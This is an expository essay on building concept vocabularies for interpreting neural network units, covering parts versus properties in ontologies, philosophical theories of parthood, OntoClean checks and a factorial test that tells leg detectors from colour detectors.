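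In both cases, the editors arranged the anatomy to give the right answer about a disease. This is risky when people use it for other purposes. For instance, someone who added up the weights of everything under "kidney structure" would include tissue outside the kidney. It would be safer to keep the anatomy accurate and write the exception into the rule for abscesses or tumours.

SNOMED International also distinguishes parts of the body from things that are merely inside it. It counts a transplanted liver as a part, but not an artificial implant. In a scan, both would lie entirely within the body's outline, so nested regions can't show this difference either.

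### An entity and a quality

Biologists have a related problem with phenotypes, the observable characteristics of organisms. Researchers who use different words for the same trait will miss one another's results. In *Linking Human Diseases to Animal Models Using Ontology-Based Phenotype Annotation* (2009), Washington, Haendel and colleagues searched a catalogue of human genes and diseases for conditions that enlarge the bones. "Large bones" returned 264 records, "enlarged bones" 87, "huge bones" 4 and "increased bone growth" 612.

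One remedy is a list of ready-made terms, such as "small ears". The Mammalian Phenotype Ontology, which researchers use mainly for mice, is one such list. Another remedy is to let curators, the people who enter findings in a database, build each description from two lists. They choose an entity, usually a body part, from an anatomy ontology and a quality from PATO, the Phenotype and Trait Ontology. "Small ears" becomes the entity "ear" plus the quality "small".

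The geneticist Michael Ashburner proposed PATO in 2002. In *Using ontologies to describe mouse phenotypes*, Gkoutos, Green and colleagues (2004) developed the idea into a scheme that records the entity, the attribute and its value separately, as in "eye, colour, pink". They warned that a ready-made list of terms can become unmanageable, since just adding "increased" and "decreased" wherever they apply would greatly enlarge it. The links between terms also become easier to overlook.

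The scheme also records how researchers made each observation. In one hearing test, they play a click and watch for a reflex movement. A mouse that doesn't move may be deaf or unable to make the movement. If the database recorded only "impaired hearing", nobody could later correct the entry if the real problem was movement.

Composed descriptions state the relation between a part and a property, while readers of the bird attributes in CUB have to infer it from the names. *Integrating phenotype ontologies across multiple species* (Mungall, Gkoutos and colleagues, 2010) combines the entity "femur" and the quality "shape" to mean "a shape that inheres in a femur". A reasoner can therefore use information about femurs and about shapes separately.

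Mungall and colleagues used this to check the ready-made list. They wrote equivalent composed descriptions for 5,156 of the 7,048 mouse terms (73%). For the terms that involve cell types, a reasoner then suggested 88 missing "is a kind of" links. A curator accepted 48, rejected 22 and partly accepted one, and the other 17 were still undecided. One accepted link put "Purkinje cell degeneration" under "neuron degeneration". Without it, a search for neurodegeneration had missed mice whose Purkinje cells, a type of neuron, were degenerating.

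The same experiment needed links between parts. The mouse list classified "asymmetric snout" as a kind of "abnormal facial morphology", but the reasoner couldn't reproduce this until a curator recorded in the anatomy ontology that the snout is part of the face. If a part has an abnormal shape, then so does the whole, at least when the claim about the whole is as vague as "abnormal". A more specific quality may not carry over, since a mouse with a short snout need not have a short face.

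Absent parts need different treatment. Mungall and colleagues object to combining "spleen" with "absent", because a missing spleen can't have properties. They prefer to describe the abdomen as lacking a spleen, so that the property belongs to the whole. An absent spleen is then an abnormality of the abdomen, but not an absent abdomen. Many curators still use the simpler "spleen" plus "absent".

### How consistently curators compose descriptions

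Curators have more freedom when they compose descriptions, so they can disagree in more ways. Dahdul, Manda and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation of phenotypes using ontologies*, asked three experienced curators to describe the same 463 traits from seven studies of vertebrates. The curators worked separately but shared written guidelines. Their descriptions matched exactly in only 26% of comparisons.

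Many of the others were close, so the researchers also used two measures that give partial credit. The first, Jaccard similarity, is the number of broader terms that cover both descriptions divided by the number that cover at least one. The second is based on how specific, and therefore how informative, the narrowest shared term is.

| | Jaccard similarity | Information measure |
|---|---|---|
| curators with one another | 54% | 80% |
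| software with curators | 37% | 66% |

These scores somewhat overstate how well the curators agreed. A curator could write several descriptions of one trait, but both measures used only the best-matching pair, so an extra description that only one curator thought necessary would not lower the scores.

The curators first worked from the short descriptions alone, then repeated the task with access to the original publications and other sources. They changed their answers for more than half the traits, but they did not agree with one another significantly more often.

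Some disagreements were about close synonyms, such as "unfused from" and "separated from". Others were about how to divide a description between entity and quality:

- For "pelvic plate semicircular, present", one annotation gave the entity "semicircular pelvic plate" the quality "present". Another gave the entity "pelvic plate" the quality "semicircular".
- For weak "dermal sculpture" on the roof of a skull, one curator treated the sculpting as part of the skull. Another treated a sculpted surface as a quality that the skull has.

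The second case gives particular reason to doubt that careful training will settle what is a part and what is a property, because both curators looked at the same words, used the same guidelines and had at least a year of practice.

The researchers later had the curators agree on a single set of descriptions. This consensus version records "horns: present, multi-cusped" only as multi-cusped horns, because horns must be present to have a shape, and recording both would count one observation twice. The consensus is not clearly right, however. When six authors from the original studies ranked the different versions, the consensus had an average rank of 2.55, hardly better than the best single curator's 2.62.

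Ready-made terms would probably reduce the disagreement. Mungall and colleagues describe an informal poll in which curators composed different descriptions of an animal whose internal organs were mirrored left to right, although the ready-made list has the term "situs inversus" for this condition. Dahdul and colleagues also expect ready-made terms to help, but did not test this. They cite an earlier experiment in which curators who used ready-made terms for gene functions chose the same term 39% of the time. That is higher than 26%, but the tasks were too different for a fair comparison.

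A ready-made list may lack the term a curator needs. For example, if only some of the organs are mirrored, the curator has to use the general term or wait for a new one. A mixed system avoids most of this problem by giving each ready-made term an equivalent composed description, so a program can translate between them. *The Monarch Initiative in 2019* describes such a system, which links the ready-made terms for mice, humans and flies with the composed descriptions for zebrafish. Ready-made lists are also still growing. Bello, Anagnostopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding and refining the Mammalian Phenotype Ontology to enhance disease model discovery*, added terms for human diseases and aligned the mouse list more closely with the human one.

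### Which claims about a leg are also claims about a cat?

The lesson for concept vocabularies is that a part-of link does not determine which claims pass from part to whole. Someone has to state this for each kind of claim, as Suntisrivaraporn and colleagues did for injuries and amputations. The same applies to claims about a network. Suppose a vocabulary records that a cat's leg is part of the cat, and a researcher has tested a unit on cats' legs:

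| Finding about legs | Does the same hold for cats? |
|---|---|
| The unit is active somewhere on a leg. | Yes, it is active somewhere on a cat. |
| The unit is active all over the leg. | No, it may be inactive on the rest of the cat. |
| The unit responds whenever a leg is visible. | No, it may not respond to a cat whose legs are hidden. |
| The unit responds only to black legs. | No, the rest of the cat can be any colour. |

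The first finding behaves like an injury and the second like an amputation. A researcher who writes only "the unit detects legs" hasn't said which kind of finding they mean, so a program can't determine whether to also count the unit as a cat detector.

Some claims also pass from a whole to its parts. Inflammation throughout the heart must include the heart muscle, although a reasoner could not conclude this from either the triples or the 2007 rules. Similarly, a unit that is active all over cats is also active on their legs, so its match with "leg" is not necessarily a separate finding.

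## Whether a property is itself a part

The curators who disagreed about the sculpted skull all assumed that parts and qualities are different sorts of things, which not every philosopher accepts. On some theories, a cat's blackness is as much a part of the cat as its tail is. On others, blackness is part of the concept of a black cat but not part of any cat.

### A tail comes off, a colour doesn't

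Neither DOLCE nor Basic Formal Ontology (BFO) allows a property to be part of the object that has it. The OBO Foundry, a library of biological ontologies that use BFO, applies this rule in its notes on "part of". A petal's colour is a "specifically dependent continuant" and the petal is an "independent continuant", so the colour can't be part of the petal, and editors should use "inheres in" instead.

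Otte, Beverley and Ruttenberg (2021), in *Basic Formal Ontology*, apply BFO to a flower that is red in summer and brown in autumn. They treat the petal as part of the flower and the colour as something the petal bears. The same colour persists through the change, first as an instance of red and later as an instance of brown. Borgo and colleagues model the same flower in DOLCE. They also keep one colour throughout, but they describe the change as a move from a point in the red region of a colour space to a point in the brown region.

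The distinction between a colour and its position in the colour space comes from the way people talk. WonderWeb, the research project that published DOLCE's founding report in 2003, gives the example "The color of this rose turned to brown in one week." This must be about something that belongs to the rose and can change, because a shade of red never turns brown. "Red is opposite to green" is about regions of the colour space. The rose's exact shade is part of the red region, which is part of the whole space, but neither the shade nor the red region is part of the rose.

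A good argument for treating parts and properties differently is that parts can come off. WonderWeb uses the example of Tibbles, a cat well known to philosophers, whose tail is part of Tibbles before someone cuts it off but not afterwards:

P(Tail, Tibbles, before the cut) ∧ ¬P(Tail, Tibbles, after the cut)

The tail can survive the cut. Tibbles's colour can't survive without Tibbles.

Dependence can't be the whole explanation, though. Olson (2017) points out in *Properties as parts of ordinary objects* that some followers of Aristotle deny that a dog's heart can exist without the dog, but usually still count it as a part. Similarly, in DOLCE a bump can't exist without the object it is on, but both belong to the same broad category, so the rules allow the bump to be part of the object.

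What excludes colours is their category. WonderWeb did not define parthood for qualities at all, because nobody seemed to need it. Borgo and Masolo (2009), in *Foundational Choices in DOLCE*, extend parthood to everything that exists in time, but require parts to stay in the same category as the whole:

φ(y) ∧ P(x, y) → φ(x)

Here φ can stand for objects, events or one type of quality, such as colours. If y is an object, every part of y is an object, so a colour can't be one of its parts.

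A colour can still be part of another colour. Under a further axiom, the sum of two objects' colours is the colour of the two objects together. The colour of a cat's leg is therefore part of the colour of the whole cat if such sums exist, which Borgo and Masolo leave open.

A sceptic will object that the category rule assumes what it should prove. WonderWeb's answer is that DOLCE's categories describe how people perceive and talk about the world, not its ultimate structure. Otte and colleagues can't say this about BFO, because they want it to describe reality and not just language. They instead adopt the principle that nobody should assume one kind of entity reduces to another, so the sceptic has to show that objects reduce to properties.

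### A chair composed of its properties

In *A One Category Ontology*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that properties are the only basic kind of thing. On her view, everything else, from people to stars, is a sum of properties, which are its parts in the familiar sense.

In *Logical Parts*, Paul (2002) begins with a large red chair in her office. Its spatial parts fill smaller regions than the whole chair does. In her theory, the chair's redness is also a part of the chair, but not a spatial one.

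Her main argument is that this theory is simpler. A theory with both objects and properties needs an extra relation, instantiation, to connect them. Older bundle theories, which also build objects out of properties, need a special relation to hold each bundle together. Paul's theory needs only composition. She thinks the distinction between objects and properties has no better support than "philosophical habit and prejudice".

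Two objections have fairly quick replies:

- **The aeroplane's weight.** The philosopher Peter Simons argued that if you take an aeroplane to pieces, you won't find its weight among them. *The Concreteness of Objects* replies that this presupposes that all parts are spatial, whereas Paul counts properties as "logical parts".
- **Square and round.** *L.A. Paul's logical parts*, a blog post about the 2002 paper, points out that if any things at all compose something, then squareness and roundness do too, and the result would be both square and round. Paul's later essay restricts which properties can combine. The restrictions are basic facts with no further explanation, so the theory is a little less simple than it first appears.

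Combining spatial and logical parts creates a harder problem. Olson has electrons as parts, and each electron has a mass of about 9.11 × 10⁻³¹ kg. If this mass is part of the electron, and parts of parts are parts, then it is also part of Olson, whose own mass is much greater. In the same way, the blackness of one leg would be part of a mostly white cat, so having a property can't simply mean having it as a part.

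Olson rejects the bundle theory but suggests repairing it by saying that a thing has a property if the property is both part of the thing and "in" it. But "in" is then a technical term, and it doesn't explain why Olson's skin colour is in him while his electrons' masses are not.

A bundle theorist could also say that atoms and properties are parts in two different senses, so a property that is part of an atom need not be part of the object the atom is part of. This seems to me the better reply, but it gives up some of the simplicity that made the theory attractive.

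### Chains that mix kinds of part

Similar problems occur with ordinary parts. In *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations* (1987), Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann sorted everyday uses of "part" into six kinds:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| component of an object | the handle of a cup |
| member of a collection | a tree in a forest |
| portion of a mass | a slice of a pie |
| stuff of an object | the steel in a bicycle |
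| feature of an activity | paying, when shopping |
| place in an area | an oasis in a desert |

They argued that transitivity holds along a chain if every link is the same kind of part relation, but may fail if the kinds differ. Righetti (2024), in *The Mereology of Concepts*, gives an example similar to the musician's hand and the orchestra: a person's finger is a component of their hand, and the person is a member of a university department, but the finger is not part of the department.

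In BFO, by contrast, members of a group also count as parts of it, and parthood is transitive, so a department member's finger is part of the department but not a member of it. Membership is not transitive in BFO. For example, a player can be a member of a club, and the club a member of a league, without the player being a member of the league. A vocabulary may therefore need separate links for parthood and membership.

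None of the six kinds connects a thing to its properties. Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann list attribution, the relation between a thing and its attributes, among the relations people may confuse with parthood. The argument about Olson's electrons fails in much the same way as the argument about the finger, because it moves from a spatial link to a different kind of link.

### Sweetness as part of the concept of fruit

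Righetti asks what parts concepts have, treating a concept as a bundle of features. If someone describes fruit as sweet, sweetness is part of their concept of fruit, even though a quality would not normally count as part of a physical thing. Sweetness can be part of the concept even if some fruits, such as lemons, aren't sweet.

She builds on the work of the philosopher Kit Fine, who calls it "something of a philosopher's myth" that only material things have parts. Letters are parts of words, for example. Fine also distinguishes permanent parts from temporary ones. A pint is always part of a quart, but a tyre is part of a car only until someone removes it.

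Concepts seem to have both replaceable and irreplaceable properties. Video games have changed the concept of a game since the 1950s, but being an activity is still part of it. Righetti compares such concepts to a rock band that can replace anyone except its frontman. The same property can be replaceable in one concept and not in another. Psychologists she quotes suggest that people could imagine an orange that wasn't round without changing their idea of an orange much, but would have to completely rethink their idea of a wheel to imagine one that wasn't round.

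The main difficulty is again transitivity. "Used mostly to transport people" is part of the concept of a car, and "car" is part of the concept of a car bomb, but car bombs are not used mostly to transport people.

Righetti replies that these are different kinds of part because they come from different operations. One operation collects features into a concept, and the other combines whole concepts into a compound. She compares them using four principles from Fine:

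| Principle | Collecting features | Combining concepts |
|---|---|---|
| A single ingredient gives just that ingredient. | yes | yes |
| Grouping the ingredients makes no difference. | yes | no |
| Repeating an ingredient makes no difference. | yes | yes |
| Order makes no difference. | yes | no |

Word order matters in compounds because a "tool weapon" is a weapon and a "weapon tool" is a tool. Grouping matters because incompatible features can cancel out. If two concepts lose a feature when they combine, a third concept added later can restore it, but if all three combine at once, the feature is permanently lost.

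These results depend on simplifying assumptions, such as treating each concept as an unordered list of features. They show that Righetti's reply is coherent, but they don't show that people's concepts work this way.

In an unordered list, a part's properties can also be mistaken for properties of the whole. Righetti's example of one concept inside another is "vehicle" inside "car". Replacing "vehicle" with its own features does no harm, because a car *is* a vehicle. But if the list for "car" contained "wheel", replacing it with the features of a wheel would add "round" and wrongly describe the car as round. The list has to contain "has wheels" instead, which keeps the relation between the car and its wheels inside the feature.

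Otsuka (2024), in *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts*, distinguishes a concept's intent, the properties that define it, from its extent, the things it applies to. A more general concept has fewer defining properties but applies to more things. The intent of "animal" is therefore part of the intent of "cat", while the set of cats is part of the set of animals, and neither is a part in the sense that a leg is part of a cat.

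### Cutting out a leg and changing its colour

Researchers can label a network without settling these disputes. The view that properties inhere in things is compatible with Righetti's view, because Righetti's is about concepts rather than things. A vocabulary can record both that blackness inheres in a leg and that "black" is an ingredient of the concept "black leg".

A program that treats ingredients as physical parts can get their relation to the whole backwards. It can reasonably use the rule that a part's pixels lie inside those of the whole, as a leg's pixels lie inside a cat's. Applied to "black" and "black leg", the same rule would imply that all black pixels lie on black legs. In fact, the pixels of black legs are a subset of the black pixels.

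Paul's theory is different because it treats the leg and the blackness as parts of the same physical thing. A researcher who accepted it would still need to distinguish the two. She can cut the leg out of a photograph and fill the gap with background, leaving the rest of the cat as it was, but she can't remove the blackness without giving the leg another colour. Even converting the photograph to greyscale makes the leg some shade of grey.

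WonderWeb mentions a possible exception, an object that loses its colour by becoming transparent, but sets it aside. The exception wouldn't help here, because a perfectly transparent leg looks the same as a missing one in a photograph.

A researcher who removes a leg from a picture can compare the picture with and without it. If she recolours the leg instead, there is no obvious colour to compare it with, so the result may depend on which colours she chooses, as it did with the comparison pictures for concept vectors. A unit that responds to a black leg but not to a white one may be responding to black or to anything dark. Testing a dark brown leg would help to tell which.

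Cutting out a part also changes some properties of the whole. A cat with one leg removed has a different outline and is no longer four-legged, so a unit's weaker response does not prove that it was detecting the leg itself. Recolouring the leg removes none of the cat's spatial parts, but it does change the colour of the cat as a whole.

Some concepts, such as a tabby's stripes, are harder to classify as parts or properties. A researcher can cut a single dark stripe out of a picture of the cat, so the stripe behaves like a part, but being striped is a property of the whole coat. If she replaces every stripe with plain fur, the same edit removes many parts and changes one property. Reporting exactly what she changed is probably more useful than arguing about whether it was a part or a property.

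A researcher who accepted Paul's theory would also need two kinds of link in her vocabulary. If "black is part of this leg" and "this leg is part of this cat" used the same transitive link, it would follow that black is part of the cat. A program that equated having a property with having it as a part would then describe a white cat with one black leg as black.

Mixing parts and properties would also distort any measure of how much of a cat a network's labels cover. Olson explains that on theories like Paul's, a dog consists entirely of atoms and also, at a deeper level, entirely of properties. Each list is complete, so adding them would count the dog twice. Similarly, if a network's labels for a cat's head, body, legs and tail cover the whole cat, a label for "black" can't cover any more of it, because black is a property of the cat rather than another piece.

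## Building and scoring a vocabulary that keeps parts and properties apart

A program can tell parts from properties only if someone has recorded which entries in its vocabulary are which. Most of the methods needed for this already exist in ontology engineering, computer vision and neuroscience. A researcher could combine them in six steps:

1. List whole things and their parts. Ramanathan, Kalia and colleagues (2023), in *PACO*, did this for 75 everyday objects. They searched the web for pictures of, for example, "parts of a car", and kept the parts that are visible in most examples and easy to distinguish.
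2. Store each property as a dimension and a value, such as "colour" and "black". Guarino and Welty, in *An Overview of OntoClean*, recommend this, and biologists' entity–quality descriptions are similar.
3. Use separate links for kinds, parts and materials, as DOLCE does.
4. Check the "is a kind of" links with OntoClean, Guarino and Welty's method for finding mistakes in hierarchies.
5. Test each promising label on pictures that vary the part and the property separately. Neuroscientists test neurons in much the same way.
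6. Report separate counts for each type of label. Ramanathan and colleagues report accuracy separately for objects and parts, and for colours, patterns, materials and reflectance.

### Six entries for a black cat's leg

| Entry | Type | Bearer | Dimension | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mammal | kind | none | none | broader than "cat" |
| cat | object | none | none | kind of mammal |
| cat's leg | part | none | none | part of cat; kind of leg |
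| fur | material | none | none | makes up a cat's coat |
| black | property value | any visible thing | colour | excludes "white" for the same surface |
| black cat's leg | part, as a combination | cat's leg | colour: black | kind of cat's leg; combines "black" and "cat's leg" |

"Cat" and "leg" also name kinds, but the type "kind" is for entries that only group others, such as "mammal". "Black cat's leg" needs an entry only if a unit responds to the combination.

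Ramanathan and colleagues scored "dog leg" rather than "leg" because a dog's leg and a chair's leg look so different. That is sensible for training a program to find legs, but a researcher studying a network can't assume that the network treats the two kinds of leg differently. The vocabulary should therefore also have an entry for "leg", with "dog leg" and "chair leg" as kinds of leg.

The type also separates different uses of one word. In PACO, "logo" is a part of a hat and also a pattern that a surface can have, and "text" has the same two uses. A flat list that merged them would repeat Broden's problem with doors.

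### Checking the "is a kind of" links

OntoClean asks a few questions about each entry and uses the answers to reject bad links. Three of its ideas matter most here:

- **Rigidity.** A label is rigid if nothing it applies to could stop being that sort of thing. "Person" is usually rigid. "Student" is anti-rigid, because every student could stop being one.
- **Identity.** This is about what makes two instances the same or different.
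- **Unity.** This is about what holds an instance together as a whole.

If one label subsumes another, the narrower one must inherit any identity or unity criterion the broader one has. An anti-rigid label can't subsume a rigid one, and a label for things that need not be wholes can't subsume a label for things that must be. *Evaluating Ontological Decisions with Ontoclean* applies these ideas to some tempting mistakes:

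| Proposed link | Why it fails | Better relation |
|---|---|---|
| Every engine is a car. | A car must be able to carry people, and an engine need not. | An engine can be part of a car. |
| Every engine is a car part. | An engine moved to a boat is still an engine but no longer a car part. | This engine is part of this car. |
| Every time interval is a time duration. | 1:00–2:00 on Tuesday and 2:00–3:00 on Wednesday are two intervals but only one duration. | An interval has a duration. |
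| Every ocean is water. | An ocean is a whole, while an amount of water can be scattered anywhere. | An ocean consists of water. |

The "every … is a …" test easily catches the first mistake. The other three sound natural in English, so a vocabulary needs a stricter check. It is a mistake to confuse an interval with its duration, which is a property like the colour of a leg, or an ocean with water, which is a material like the fur of a coat.

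Guarino and Welty conclude that "red" is of little use in a hierarchy of kinds and should be a value of the attribute "colour". If its instances are red things, they include apples and peppers, which share no identity or unity criterion, and most red things could have been another colour. By the same reasoning, "black" should not be the parent of "panther", even in a dataset where every panther is black.

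The rigidity rule had a logical flaw. Guarino and Welty originally counted φ as subsuming ψ if everything that is ψ is in fact φ:

∀x (ψ(x) → φ(x))

They said that the rule followed from their definitions. Kaplan, in *Towards a Consistent Logical Framework for Ontological Analysis*, disproved this with a model that has one individual and two possible worlds. With the engine as the individual, it looks like this:

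| | Actual world | Other possible world |
|---|---|---|
| It is an engine (ψ). | true | true |
| It is a car part (φ). | true | false |

"Engine" is rigid and "car part" is anti-rigid, but in the actual world every engine is a car part. An anti-rigid label therefore subsumes a rigid one, which the rule forbids. Kaplan's repair is to require subsumption to hold in every possible world:

□∀x (ψ(x) → φ(x))

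Guarino and Welty's overview defines subsumption this way, and Welty and Andersen (2005), in *Towards OntoClean 2.0*, cite Kaplan for the stronger definition.

The difference matters for concept vocabularies because a dataset shows only what happens to be true of its pictures. If every tabby thing in a dataset is a cat, the weaker definition makes "tabby thing" a kind of cat. A person or a language model therefore has to judge whether a tabby cushion is possible.

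Kaplan also showed that recording only whether a label has an identity criterion is nearly useless, because a trivial formula provides one for any label with at least two instances. Comparing particular criteria still works, as with intervals and durations.

Later critics asked what rigidity implies about times when a thing does not exist, such as whether Aristotle is still a person. Welty and Andersen accept the different answers as different kinds of rigidity, and think an ontology should make clear which one it uses. A vocabulary for labelling photographs can probably ignore this problem.

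### Auditing three real labels

Broden's doors can be objects or parts of cars, and the engine example suggests how to treat them. Unlike being a car part, being a door is rigid, so "door" should have one fixed type and optional "part of" links. The count then won't depend on how many cars the dataset contains.

Sen Sarma and colleagues gave six neurons the label **"snowy mountain"**. "Snow" names a material and "mountain" an object. A snowy mountain is a kind of mountain, but it isn't a kind of snow, for the same reason that an ocean isn't a kind of water. "Snowy" is also anti-rigid, since the snow can melt. The label is therefore a combination.

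*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* uses the bird attribute "striped belly" to explain why it matches labels to groups of features. An autoencoder might have one feature for stripes and another for bellies, and neither would match the label well alone. "Striped" is a property value and "belly" is a part, so a striped belly requires both. However, the study's matching procedure joins features with OR, which requires only one of them.

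Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs show a striped belly, and both features are active on all 50. The study's score, F1, is twice the number of photographs that have the attribute and activate the features, divided by the sum of the number that have the attribute and the number that activate the features:

| Features | Photographs that activate them | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| belly | 500 | 0.18 |
| stripes | 200 | 0.40 |
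| belly OR stripes | 640 | 0.14 |
| belly AND stripes | 60 | 0.91 |

The procedure would choose the stripes feature and stop, because adding the belly feature with OR lowers the score. OR suits kinds, as when separate features for sparrows and finches together cover "small songbird". If the vocabulary recorded each concept's type, a program could join a part to its property with AND and join several kinds with OR.

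### The four-way contrast test

Even with an audited vocabulary, a researcher still has to test whether a unit that responds to black legs is detecting legs, the colour black or the combination. This test needs four groups of image patches: black legs, legs of other colours, black things that aren't legs, and things that are neither black nor legs.

Statisticians call this a factorial design. *How does this interaction affect me?* (2020) traces it to nineteenth-century agricultural experiments and notes that Ronald Fisher emphasized in 1926 that it was the only way to learn about interactions. Neuroscientists use it to tell whether a neuron responds to one variable, to the sum of two, or to particular combinations.

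In the invented examples below, each firing rate is the share of patches on which a unit is active:

| Unit | Black leg | Other leg | Black non-leg | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| part | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| property | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.77 | 0.04 |
| combination | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| sum | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.04 |

All four units fire on 80% of black legs, so a researcher who looked only at black legs could not tell them apart. Three numbers summarize the differences:

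- leg effect = [(black leg − black non-leg) + (other leg − neither)] / 2
- black effect = [(black leg − other leg) + (black non-leg − neither)] / 2
- interaction = (black leg − other leg) − (black non-leg − neither)

| Unit | Leg effect | Black effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| part | 0.745 | 0.015 | 0.01 |
| property | 0.025 | 0.735 | 0.01 |
| combination | 0.385 | 0.375 | 0.65 |
| sum | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

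The interaction needs to be read before the separate effects of leg and black. The combination unit hardly responds to white legs or black pianos, so its sizeable effects for leg and black reflect one finding, "black leg". Someone who looked only at those two effects would report two findings. The "sum" unit has nearly the same two effects but no interaction, so it responds to legs and to black separately.

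All these patterns have counterparts in the brain. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* (Taylor and Xu, 2024) cites earlier studies of neurons that respond to particular combinations of colour and form. *Reconciling persistent and dynamic hypotheses of working memory coding in prefrontal cortex* found that most neurons that responded to both location and reward added the two signals.

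With 100 patches in each group, the interaction has a standard error of about 0.06, so an interaction of 0.65 is clearly different from zero, while 0.01 is indistinguishable from it. If the rates are less clear-cut, shuffling can help. *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* compared each neuron's result with 1,000 results from randomly shuffled firing rates.

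Three details can easily spoil the test:

- **The cut-off for "active".** Suppose a unit's average activation is 2 for black legs, 1 for other legs, 1 for black non-legs and 0 for neither. It simply adds leg and black. With a cut-off of 1.5, however, it might fire on almost every black leg and on almost nothing else, which looks like a strong interaction. The researcher should therefore compute the interaction for average activations too.
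- **The choice of patches.** The groups should be similar in size and position. Black non-legs should include black tails and bodies as well as pianos and tyres, since otherwise a detector for black animals could pass as a detector for black legs.
- **Where the unit responds.** *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) reports features that are not localized in the image. For these, activity on the leg's own patch may be misleading, and the researcher should measure the response to the whole picture. She then also needs pictures of a white leg beside something black, to check that the unit isn't responding to the two separately.

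### When one of the groups is empty

Sometimes a group has no pictures. If all the legs in a dataset are black, the part unit's row becomes 0.80, ?, 0.05, 0.04, and the combination unit's becomes 0.80, ?, 0.09, 0.04. The missing rate was the one that separated them (0.78 for the part unit, 0.10 for the combination unit). From the other three rates, we can tell that neither unit is a general detector of black things, but not whether either needs the leg to be black.

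What to do depends on why the group is empty.

If the missing pictures are merely rare, the researcher can collect more. Ramanathan and colleagues score a pair such as "red car wheel" only if their test set has at least one example with the attribute and at least 40 without it. One positive example is too few for the four-way test, but setting a minimum in advance is a good idea.

When natural pictures lack a combination of part and property, a researcher can create it with an image editor. Ramanathan and colleagues avoided the query "car with a black wheel" because all cars have black wheels, but an editor can make the wheel white or recolour a bird's wing. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* edited one attribute of a bird at a time and tried to preserve its identity, pose and background. The researchers checked the results with an attribute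 predictor and removed failures by hand. A white wheel may still be so unlike the network's training data that the network's response is hard to interpret, so researchers should report results for natural and edited pictures separately.

If the pictures are logically impossible, such as pictures of cats that aren't mammals, editing can't produce them. The researcher can still choose the narrower label, "cat", if the unit doesn't respond to other mammals.

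When she can't fill a group, the accurate label is "leg or black leg, not separated". This is clumsy, but better than just "leg".

### Rules for counting

Four rules would prevent most double counting:

1. Give separate totals for objects, parts, property values, materials and combinations. Adding them together treats a cat and its colour as two things of the same sort.
2. Group nested labels that no test has separated, and count units with the same unresolved labels once, for example as "cat or leg".
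3. Count a combination once, under "combinations", and not again under each ingredient.
4. State how many units and labels the study tested, and how many tests had an empty group.

Suppose a layer has five units, and a flat method reports every label that passes its threshold:

| Unit | Labels that pass | Result after testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | leg, cat | part: leg |
| 2 | black | property value: black |
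| 3 | leg, cat, black | combination: black leg |
| 4 | cat, leg | cat or leg, not separated |
| 5 | leg, cat | cat or leg, not separated |

The flat method has ten matches but only three different labels, and neither number summarizes the layer well. Under the rules, the layer has one part, one property value, one combination and one unresolved group. It would be wrong to report that two units detect legs on their own.

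A fifth rule for sparse autoencoders is not to judge them only by how well their features match human labels. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* found that even untrained autoencoders match labels better as their dictionaries grow, because there are more features to choose from, so the study subtracts the untrained score. In one type of autoencoder trained on bird pictures, larger dictionaries matched labels better up to 2,048 features but became worse at responding correctly when an attribute changed.

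### What the extra structure costs

A vocabulary with an entry for every part–property pair grows quickly. PACO has 200 part names, which become 456 object-specific parts such as "dog leg". It also has 55 attributes: 29 colours, 10 patterns and markings, 13 materials and 3 levels of reflectance. Pairing every object-specific part with every attribute would require 25,080 entries, and pairing whole objects with attributes would add 4,125. Storing the objects, parts and attributes separately takes only 586 entries.

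The number of tests need not multiply in the same way. If a layer has 512 units and each has three plausible part–property pairs, that makes 1,536 tests. These can share the same recorded activations, so they need little computation, and most of the effort goes into labelling the pictures.

PACO already covers much of this, with 641,000 part masks in about 77,000 images and attribute labels for about 297,000 parts. *Real Classification by Description* (2024) gives a typical annotation: "The rim of the bowl is black." PACO also records which attributes an annotated part lacks, and this information is needed to assemble the group of legs that aren't black. *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) still preferred PACO to other attribute datasets because PACO's labels are systematic.

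The dataset has some awkward gaps for this purpose:

- Its only animal is the dog, so it could supply black dogs' legs but not black cats' legs.
- All the legs of one dog share a single mask, so the labels can't show that only the left front leg is black.
- Labelling every object was too expensive, so for the images from one of its two sources the annotators described at most one object of each category per picture.
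- Ramanathan and colleagues raised the accuracy of the attribute labels to just over 85%. If 15% of the supposedly non-black legs were really black, the combination unit's rate for "other leg" would rise from 0.10 to about 0.21, and its interaction would look weaker than it is.

The OntoClean audit takes expert time, and experts can disagree on the tags. *AEON* (Völker 2008) describes an experiment in which three experts tagged an ontology of 266 concepts. Most of the experts approached for the task expected it to take more than a week, and some expected a month. The three who did it spent four to six hours each, and all three agreed about rigidity for fewer than half of the concepts. If they had tagged at random, each with the same proportion of rigid labels, all three would still have agreed on about 37%. They disagreed about "island", for example, because the tide can turn an island into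 a peninsula.

Language models greatly reduce the work of tagging. *Using Large Language Models for OntoClean-based Ontology Refinement* (Zhao, Vetter and Aryan, 2024) found that GPT-4 made errors in only about 4% of its identity and rigidity tags. The study tested just two ontologies, one of them a small teaching example about pizza. But GPT-4 is now old, and newer models would probably do at least as well, so the effort of producing a first draft is no longer a good reason to skip the audit. Language models don't settle questions such as whether an island could stop being an island, but for a concept vocabulary it is enough to decide once and write the decision down.

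### The case for a flat list

The case for a flat list is strong. A text file with one word per line takes almost no effort to make, and anyone can add a word without first deciding whether it names a part or a pattern, which even experts often disagree about. Language models already encode the fact that legs are parts of cats, so a researcher could query one whenever the relation matters, instead of maintaining thousands of links.

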